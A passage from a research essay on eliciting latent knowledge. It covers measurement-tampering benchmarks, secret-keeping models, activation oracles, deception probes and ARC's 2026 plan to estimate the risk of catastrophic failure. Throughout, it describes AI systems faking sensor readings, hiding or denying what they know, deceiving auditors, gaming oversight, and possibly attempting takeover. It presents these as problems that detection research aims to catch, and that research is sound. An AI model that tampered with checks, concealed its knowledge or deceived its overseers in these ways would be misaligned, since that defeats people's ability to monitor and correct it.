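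In a real success, the protector might add a piece of shiny glass, which the robber takes instead of the diamond. In a faked one, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault always report the right shine and name. All three sensors then give good readings even though the diamond is gone.

The data consist of 5,000 trusted examples, in which the actions are simple and the sensors are always right, and 20,000 untrusted examples, which include more devious actions. In 40% of the untrusted examples, the diamond is safe and all sensors indicate that it is. In another 10%, it is gone but all sensors still indicate that it is safe, and in the rest at least one sensor indicates a problem. The method under test is given the code and the sensor readings, but not labels showing which of the good readings in the untrusted set are fake. Its score is the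 chance that it ranks a random real success above a random fake.

This setup reproduces ARC's problem fairly well because two classifiers fit the trusted data perfectly. One, like the direct translator, tracks whether the diamond is there, and the other, like the human simulator, tracks whether all the sensors look fine. The second gives the same answer for real and faked successes, so it would score 0.5 at telling them apart.

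Roger and colleagues first fine-tuned a small, 350-million-parameter code model to predict the sensor readings, then tried several ways of extracting the diamond's location from it. One method trained a probe to distinguish untrusted examples where the sensors disagree from trusted examples, then applied it to the examples where all the sensors are positive. The idea is that a failed attempt at tampering leaves evidence, such as one sensor that was tampered with and one that wasn't, and that a successful attempt may look similar inside the model. Another method found the direction in the model's activations that best indicated "all sensors positive", removed it, and trained a probe on what was left.

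Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond data. It is unclear whether they came close to matching a probe trained on the true answers, because Roger and colleagues write in one place that none did and in a summary table that all four did.

They built three other datasets, with weaker results:

- In stories written by GPT-4, an AI has to make a certain profit and may try to fool an auditor. The probe for botched tampering did best but was far from perfect, and one technique that had worked on the diamonds failed.
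- In a contrived task about rewriting texts, the same probe beat the baselines but again fell well short.
- In a set of short programs, some pass all their tests but are still wrong. No technique improved much on the simplest baselines.

Of the four, the programs are the closest to something developers already face, and the diamonds are the least realistic. The models also had trouble predicting the test results, so this failure may partly reflect their size. Another possible reason is that a program can fail some tests because of an innocent mistake, so mixed results don't indicate tampering the way disagreeing sensors in the vault do.

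Roger and colleagues argue that detecting tampering may be easier than ELK in general because failed attempts leave evidence, though they admit that some kinds of tampering might never leave any. The benchmark has nothing like ARC's example of an AI that arranges to cut its own power if its plan changes. Its examples are also fixed, so no AI was trying to get past the detectors, and Roger and colleagues name this as a limitation.

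### Models that keep a secret

More recent experiments use models that decline to answer, instead of giving wrong answers as Bob does. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word was not in the training data either, so the model had to infer it. The researchers could recover the word both by clever prompting and by examining the model's internals.

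Later that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two more kinds of model. One follows an instruction encoded in Base64 and never reveals what it was. The other has learned its user's gender and gives advice to match, but denies knowing it when asked. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret, with or without help from each technique.

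The most effective technique was for the auditor to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. This or a similar technique worked over 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. Techniques that read the model's internals helped less. One was the logit lens, which takes the activations at a middle layer and computes which words the model would predict if that layer were the last. When the auditor asked the model directly about the Taboo word, nearly every technique failed to reveal it.

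Cywiński and colleagues suggest that reading the internals fell short because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at that moment. ELK in ARC's sense avoids this difficulty because the predictor has to use the fact that the diamond is gone to forecast the video. An auditor questioning a chatbot can't be sure that the chatbot is using the secret when it answers.

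Their first draft reported much better results for reading the internals of the Taboo model. They had trained it only on a few hundred conversations about the secret word, which left a bias toward the word in its activations. After they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, the advantage disappeared. So an experimenter can plant knowledge in a way that makes it unrealistically easy to find, and anyone interpreting a high score on such a test should check how the model was trained to know the secret.

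### Training a model to answer questions about activations

A probe answers only one question, but Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. These models are very nearly the reporter that ARC described in 2021.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. Early in the oracle's own computation, at each placeholder, the method adds an activation $v$ from the other model to the oracle's activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

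$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The oracle is trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about hidden instructions the other model was given, answering yes-or-no questions about a text (including whether a statement is true), and guessing the words that came just before or after.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on the secret-keeping models, which were unlike anything the oracles had seen in training. On the Taboo models, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that reads a model's internals. On the encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier technique 52%. The oracle did at least as well as the best prompting technique on two of the three kinds of secret.

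The oracle could do well on many such questions by reconstructing the text that the other model was reading and answering from that, without reading the model's knowledge. This shortcut is called text inversion, and the human simulator takes much the same shortcut with the forecast video. To rule out text inversion, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts about a hundred fictional people, such as their favourite food. They then took activations from a prompt that gave only a name, so an answer had to come from what the model had learned.

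The oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained one. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time, though less extensive training did about as well for that model. The open models could state these facts over 80% of the time when asked an open question, so their oracles recovered only a small part of what the models could state when asked. The comparison is a little unfair, because the same models scored close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, and they may not have stored the knowledge very firmly.

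Oracles also guess, often giving wrong answers with no sign of doubt, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to training that never required them to express any. Work in 2026 has mostly addressed this kind of problem. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made four changes to the training to reduce made-up and vague answers. They found the oracles much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable, and they still list text inversion among the things that make oracles hard to evaluate. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that uncertainty present in an oracle's activations doesn't show up in the confidence it writes. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether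 the oracle can put it into words. An oracle that couldn't put "theft" into words could leave the owner of the vault unaware of a theft, just as a lying one could.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona in the same model to reveal what the first one knows, on the theory that models explain their own computations better than other models can.

All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest open model was Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues examined only one commercial model, Claude Haiku 3.5. They note that real training changes a model in many more ways than the narrow fine-tuning in these tests.

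### Probes for deception, and what to test them on

Some researchers want to detect deception itself, usually with a supervised probe trained on activations labelled honest or deceptive. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others built linear probes for strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier used simple probes to catch "sleeper agents", models that misbehave when their input contains a trigger. Johnston and colleagues adapted that idea to Bob by training a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, but its average AUROC was only 0.64.

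In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that the main obstacle is a lack of reliable examples. Most of their evidence comes from closely examining tests that others had used.

One difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives a predator without any beliefs about what the predator thinks. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly when it sees a certain name may be doing something similar. If so, a probe that detects its wrong answers has learned to recognise the reflex, and could miss a model that decides to lie through reasoning.

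Another difficulty is role-play. In one benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but its reply began by describing the agent snapping to attention and feeling the adrenaline, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who would most likely write such a prompt, it guessed an AI safety researcher extremely often, which makes it hard to say whom the model was deceiving.

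A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it was very hard to talk out of this. When it was prompted to role-play, telling it to stop was nearly always enough. So if a test labels "I am Qwen" as a lie, the detector may be trained on sincere statements.

ELK doesn't depend on a model's intentions, so the problem with reflexes matters less to it, but the problem with beliefs matters just as much. Smith and colleagues find that looking only for statements the model knows to be false runs into the same problems. For example, a model trained to give a wrong answer after a trigger might know the answer is wrong, or might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. We have some evidence on this for Bob, since the correct answer was nearly as easy to read from the activations with Bob as with Alice.

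Their other suggestions have limits too. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive, which gives a trustworthy label. But a probe tested only on such cases may just be detecting talk about deception, and the dangerous models are those that don't write down their intent. When researchers train a model to deceive, as in the secret-keeping experiments, they must still establish what it believes and wants.

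### Would the same methods find what people don't know?

A human simulator would have done very well on the quirky models, because a well-informed person would give the same answers as Alice about sums, capitals and product reviews. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can avoid copying the model's output, but it doesn't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for what competent people believe. The Python vault is a better test of that difference, because anyone who trusted the sensors would be wrong on the key examples, where the readings are misleading.

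Even there, the fact in question is simple and stated in human terms. Roger and colleagues point out that for at least some of their datasets, you could ask a good language model for the answer, which is how they labelled the stories. They used smaller models trained on sensor readings to imitate a situation where that wouldn't work. None of these experiments includes ARC's hard case, a predictor whose concepts don't match ours.

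The models also had the relevant knowledge before they were trained to make Bob's mistakes. They had learned to add and to recognise capitals from ordinary text, and light fine-tuning then taught them to give different answers for one name. Mallen and colleagues warn that a model can't keep a separate, always-readable record of what every possible character believes, so their finding may not extend far beyond this set-up. With the invented biographies, fine-tuning had to supply the knowledge itself, and the oracles recovered little of it. So planting a fact isn't enough to make it easy to read, and it seems to help a great deal if the model already had the fact in a form that it uses everywhere.

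Mallen and colleagues raise a harder possibility, in which the model has no honest mode. It uses the same mechanism for every question, and that mechanism matches the truth only on questions people can check. Because nothing changes inside the model when it goes wrong, there are no Alice examples to train a probe on, and an anomaly detector has nothing to flag.

In 2021 ARC argued that models were too weak to show some of the problems it cared about. Most of the models here are not much stronger in the relevant sense, since people can still check their answers, so I'd give the failures more weight than the successes. A detector that misses a crude, deliberately planted mistake in an 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to catch a subtle one in a far more capable system. Finding the planted mistake shows only that the detector can pass an easy test. Some of the failures may come from poor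 test models, though, as with the tasks on which Llama never properly learned to answer as Bob.

Mallen and colleagues propose a better experiment. Researchers would train a model on human feedback that contains mistakes, with no name or other cue in the prompt to mark the unreliable feedback. They would then test whether a probe can detect answers that reproduce those mistakes. The errors would come from people, as they do in ARC's account of the human simulator.

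## Whether ARC's 2026 plan would solve the 2021 problem

ARC's current plan doesn't involve training a reporter or a probe. Mike Winer described it in June 2026 in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, speaking for himself and not for the whole organisation. The plan has four steps:

1. While a model trains, an algorithm watches for new structure in its weights.
2. The algorithm turns that structure into advice for an estimator. This advice is the explanation $\pi$ in the matching sampling principle (MSP).
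3. Using the advice and a description of the inputs the model will receive, the estimator calculates the chance of a catastrophic failure.
4. Developers train the model to lower that chance.

A failure could be direct, such as a coup, or indirect, such as sabotaging the training of a newer model that later stages one.

In 2021, ARC wanted an honest answer to a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The 2026 plan instead produces the probability of a precisely defined event. That probability can replace the reporter's answer only if ARC can find the explanations and define an event that captures what the owner wants to know.

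Winer wants to calculate this probability because a deceptive model can make its behaviour look good in tests. Inspecting one neuron at a time wouldn't expose the deception either, because the deception depends on how the model's parts interact. The parts that ARC analyses should therefore be simple, and their interactions shouldn't be able to produce deception. Many of ARC's algorithms are designed to achieve this by combining terms that a smart gambler with limited computing power would treat as uncorrelated.

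### Does every behaviour have an explanation?

Christiano bases his confidence on the record of mathematics and physics. In *Returning to ARC*, he imagines simulating billiard balls and finding that they favour one side of the table, or expecting a search algorithm to work 1% of the time and seeing it work 99%. He says that in essentially every case like this, people have eventually understood the result well enough for their calculations to roughly agree with the experiment. By contrast, he can count how many random maths problems a language model solves, but he can't predict the number by analysing how the model works. He thinks neural networks differ from other computations only in being much more complex, so he considers it very likely that explanations exist.

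That record may be biased, since people tend to study phenomena they have some hope of explaining. It also has possible exceptions, such as the Hadamard conjecture, which former ARC researcher David Matolcsi mentions. The conjecture says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of $+1$s and $-1$s with that many rows in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple reason why. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple explanation, a position Matolcsi called awkward for an alignment agenda.

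Even if explanations exist, ARC may be looking for the wrong kind. A comment on ARC's earlier overview of its research compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from cellular automata, simple programs like the Game of Life. Wolfram can draw a diagram in which everything follows from cellular automata, but the diagram isn't evidence that it does. The commenter found heuristic arguments useful but saw only vague support for basing the whole plan on them. For example, ARC had no guess about which independence assumptions would describe how an image network handles the random texture of a cat's fur. The commenter added that physicists had found the right mathematics for magnets by working up from real systems, not by trying to analyse every conceivable magnet.

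ARC replied that this was probably the best critique since it began working on heuristic explanations. It defended the idea that explanations should be mathematical objects rather than stories for people, but conceded that it had focused too much on one version of that idea. It also argued that ordinary interpretability research had rarely beaten simple baselines at practical tasks. The commenter answered that by this test Darwin would have earned no credit until breeders used his ideas. ARC's later result on wide networks shows that tracking departures from independence can beat sampling, but only for random weights, so the objection still applies to trained networks.

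### The cost of finding explanations

Christiano is much less confident that finding an explanation takes little more effort than finding the behaviour it explains, and gives this less than even odds. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identified the same weak point. It predicted significant progress within six months on defining explanations and on checking whether they apply to a new case, but had no simple argument for why finding them should be feasible. ARC still has no general definition and no such check, so the optimistic part of that forecast was wrong.

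He again argues from history. Mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated behaviours, so perhaps it can find their explanations too, once someone works out how to set up the search. But mathematicians sometimes needed decades to find an explanation, as with Chebyshev's observation about primes, whereas ARC's explanations have to keep pace with training.

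Matolcsi, whose critical posts ARC recommends to its readers, argued in 2025 that the search would also need a way to identify what is worth explaining. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning any theory that connects the two. A search that rewards good explanations could use up its resources rediscovering gravity before it explained anything related to deception. He saw no way to write a loss function that avoids this.

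Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer needs to divide the search in this way. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find a single explanation of roughly the same size that covers all the structure the network has learned. That explanation should help with typical questions, though a very specific question that takes $n$ bits to state may need another $n$ bits of advice. The estimator handles unstructured details by running longer, so the explanation doesn't have to include them.

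Christiano has also withdrawn ARC's earlier suggestion that some facts inside a network, such as the value of a queen in chess, might have no explanation. If a chess program is 96.2% less likely to beat a certain opponent after losing its queen, ARC now thinks an estimator should be able to calculate that figure more accurately than one could by playing many games. This makes the plan clearer and easier to refute, but he agrees that it also looks much more ambitious.

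The evidence from small models isn't encouraging so far. ARC more or less fully understands an AlgZoo model with 32 parameters, and Christiano says that explaining every model in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. One commenter reported calculating the accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo model exactly from its weights, but has kept the code private. Even if that result is right, ARC needs a method that finds explanations automatically for many kinds of network. Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed by a method that worked on several different algorithmic tasks, and that it would give him hope for more realistic cases.

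ARC doesn't yet know what form the advice should take. Winer's best guess is some kind of compression. For example, a short program containing the rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed in a sense completely describes the game-playing network AlphaZero. But using this description means repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests the advice might also include a longer program that runs faster, then a still longer and faster one, and so on.

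A related idea is an object's sophistication, roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the object looks typical. A random string is hard to compress but has low sophistication, because the description "a random string" captures everything important about it. If ARC could describe a set in which a trained network looked typical, it might be able to apply its methods for random networks to the trained one. Winer calls many of these thoughts half-baked.

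Some researchers outside ARC are more hopeful about how much structure people can find. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an older image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture. If this holds up, trained networks are less tangled than many researchers feared. ARC would still need to turn understandable neurons into accurate probabilities, and a person's description of what a neuron does may leave out the rare cases that matter most.

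### Obfuscated programs and watching training

Indistinguishability obfuscation, which ARC used as a counterexample to prize entries, is also a problem for ARC's own plan. If a network's weights were an obfuscated program, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case.

This is why ARC wants to watch the training. Whenever the model learns something, the algorithm should add it to the advice. Suppose the model discovers that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but ruin the ozone layer, and no human knows this. If the advice includes that fact, the estimated risk of a plan to use the chemicals will include the damage. Winer says that cryptography makes extracting all such facts from a finished model look completely infeasible, but that extracting them during training seems likely to be possible.

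Winer says it is very loosely correct to describe the plan as training a second, honest model, but that developers would probably use the honest model to align the ordinary network and then deploy the ordinary network for economic reasons.

Watching training would be enough if the reason for each change to the model were easy to find when the change happens. This is plausible because gradient descent makes small changes rather than inserting a finished obfuscated program. But nobody has shown that the reasons for small changes are easy to find.

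ARC's method also has to track a model from the start of training. Matolcsi asked what would happen if ARC perfected the method but a company said it no longer trained models from scratch and instead kept modifying a base model from 2024. He thought this might make the plan unworkable unless the company agreed to start again. Much of training consists of learning to predict text, so the explanation built during that stage would have to be general enough to help answer later questions about almost anything the finished system does. One commenter on *Returning to ARC* pointed out that future systems may keep learning after deployment, in which case the tracking would have to continue for as long as they learn.

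### Inputs known only from examples

ARC wants to avoid relying on samples, but developers cannot learn how often people ask a chatbot for homework help instead of relationship advice without collecting examples. Winer answers that developers can learn about the inputs from samples as long as they analyse the model mechanistically. Winer's reason is that training has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, whereas nothing comparable has happened to the parameters of nature.

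A single ReLU unit shows how this can help. Suppose its inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that is 0 but unknown to us, and we have $T$ samples. If we run the unit on each sample and average the outputs, the mean squared error is about $0.341/T$. If we instead use the samples to estimate the mean of the inputs and calculate the average output from that estimate, the mean squared error is about $0.25/T$, because a small error in the estimated mean changes the calculated output by only half as much. The second method therefore needs about 27% fewer samples for the same accuracy.

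The improvement depends on knowing that the inputs are normally distributed. If they aren't, the calculation may converge on the wrong answer however many samples we collect. Winer agrees that the method probably needs prior assumptions about the distribution. For real inputs, we might assume that a generative network with unknown parameters produced the data. ARC has spent very little time on such problems, but Winer thinks they have become well-defined technical questions.

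Matolcsi thought ARC was most likely to fail at deciding which patterns in the training data to accept without further explanation. When a model writes "Obama" after "Barack", the only explanation inside the network is that the words often occurred together in the training data. ARC has to accept some facts of this kind. But "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" is also a pattern in the data, and accepting it without further explanation would defeat the purpose of the research.

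Christiano's answer is to prefer simple facts. A network can record that "Obama" follows "Barack" with very few parameters, but the claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself. A learning system that prefers simple hypotheses wouldn't adopt that claim as a brute fact. It would have to derive the good behaviour from simpler facts and the model's weights. This answer is convincing when the behaviour comes from elaborate internal reasoning, which Christiano considers a precondition for misalignment, but it still needs to be tested on a real network.

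Models that use tools or deal with people are harder cases. A short explanation of why food appears on a shop's shelves has to include a step like "the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job". But a similar step, "a competent AI is trying to make the cameras show a diamond", explains the footage equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or fakes the picture. Matolcsi never learned how ARC would limit such steps. Winer's distinction between models and nature also becomes less clear when a model's inputs include text from other AI systems, because training has optimised those systems to look good too.

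After discussing this with colleagues, an ARC researcher agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic use of the method could avoid learning facts from data. Developers could train a second network to generate artificial inputs, which would make the distribution formally precise. But that network would also have learned from real data, so someone would then have to explain it.

### What should the estimator estimate?

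In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that the word "trying" would never appear in the system's output. The output couldn't include the statement that a chess program was trying to lose, but the estimate of the program's chance of winning would fall in games where it was trying to lose. For a takeover, he suggests asking how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if he investigated an incident. That probability should spike when the model begins its takeover attempt.

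This is a better test than asking what a person would think after watching the footage. Nobody has to carry out the investigation, so it can require far too many resources to run for every decision. Christiano imagines people shutting down all the AI systems and conducting a big investigation at the most damning moment.

Even so, the estimate depends on what the investigators would believe. Suppose that under an honest plan the diamond disappears 1% of the time, and investigators would always notice. Under a dishonest plan it always disappears, but the AI hides the theft and investigators would notice only 0.5% of the time. A perfectly accurate estimator would return 1% for the honest plan and 0.5% for the dishonest one, so training against its estimates would favour the theft. The human simulator makes the same mistake, though it imitates a less thorough observer. ARC had raised the same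 problem about contest entrants' proposals to expose tampering by experiment.

Christiano concedes that a takeover might leave nothing for an investigation to find. He still thinks answering the questions an investigation could settle would be hugely important, would give ARC most of what it wants, and would require solving the core difficulties of alignment. To cover the remaining cases, ARC would have to refer to the causes of what people observe. For example, it might define the presence of a diamond as the property that causes certain regularities in the footage. Christiano has some ideas about why this should work but says they are far from a complete explanation.

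Defining the diamond by its usual effects brings back the problem of mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which ARC hasn't managed to define. Even if the other parts of the plan all succeeded, they could still fail to distinguish a safe diamond from a theft that nobody could ever discover. They would catch a great many dangerous models, including those that wait until after deployment to do something obviously terrible. But ARC still holds to its worst-case standard, and ELK would remain unsolved by that standard.

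The same gap appears when developers choose what they want the model to do. Winer favours an AI that keeps its user safe, helps them learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their future self. Such an AI must make the world better by that future self's standards rather than influence the person into approving. Winer calls this a real technical problem and considers the choice of target the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

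One commenter objected more broadly that nothing inside a model determines which differences in its computation matter to people. To judge whether an employee did what a manager wanted, you need to know the purpose of the request, any mistakes behind it, the employee's other obligations and the effects on other people. A complete account of the employee's brain wouldn't be enough. The objection seems right for many everyday requests, but it is less of a problem for the narrow version of ELK, which deliberately avoids such questions.

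Another commenter asked why a model that games its training wouldn't learn to game the explanations instead. Christiano replied that a mechanistic estimate can depend on what the model would do outside training, unlike a loss based only on its behaviour in training. But training a model to lower its estimated risk will also favour models whose risk the estimator underestimates. ARC's theorem on wide networks limits the average error over random networks, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for a network trained to get a low one. The plan needs an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it.

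### Christiano's odds and the time left

Christiano sees ARC's work as a backup. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. He expects people would then have months or years to find another approach and would spend much of that time on emergencies, so he wants to do some of the thinking in advance.

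He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Success would mean finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, handling real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of a takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the bet fails, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

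Matolcsi thought the ambitious plan had roughly zero chance of working, though he was nervous about saying so. He compared ARC to people building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another paving the road in New York. He made this estimate before the plan took its current form, and in 2026 he told Christiano that he was no longer close enough to the work to discuss it properly.

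One commenter argued that existing alignment techniques are mostly reinforcement learning in hand-made environments, and saw no deployed method with a real chance of working on much stronger systems. If so, the need for a backup is greater than Christiano's figures suggest. Another dismissed the plan as a bet on P = NP, the conjecture (which most computer scientists doubt) that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano answered that the plan might well fail but has little to do with P = NP, because ARC doesn't need to find every hidden explanation, only those it can record while watching a network learn. A third commenter warned that compact explanations of how AI systems think could also help developers build more efficient systems, which is a real drawback if the research succeeds.

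ARC may have very little time. In his September *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over the next year and 15% over three years. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. He also thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. To speed up its work, ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its research as possible.

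In mid-November 2026, the newest post on ARC's website was still Winer's from June, though ARC also publishes elsewhere. Winer had said that ARC didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which it has to find structure and give it to an estimator. A good example in a simple setting would be a huge win, Winer said, and continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag.
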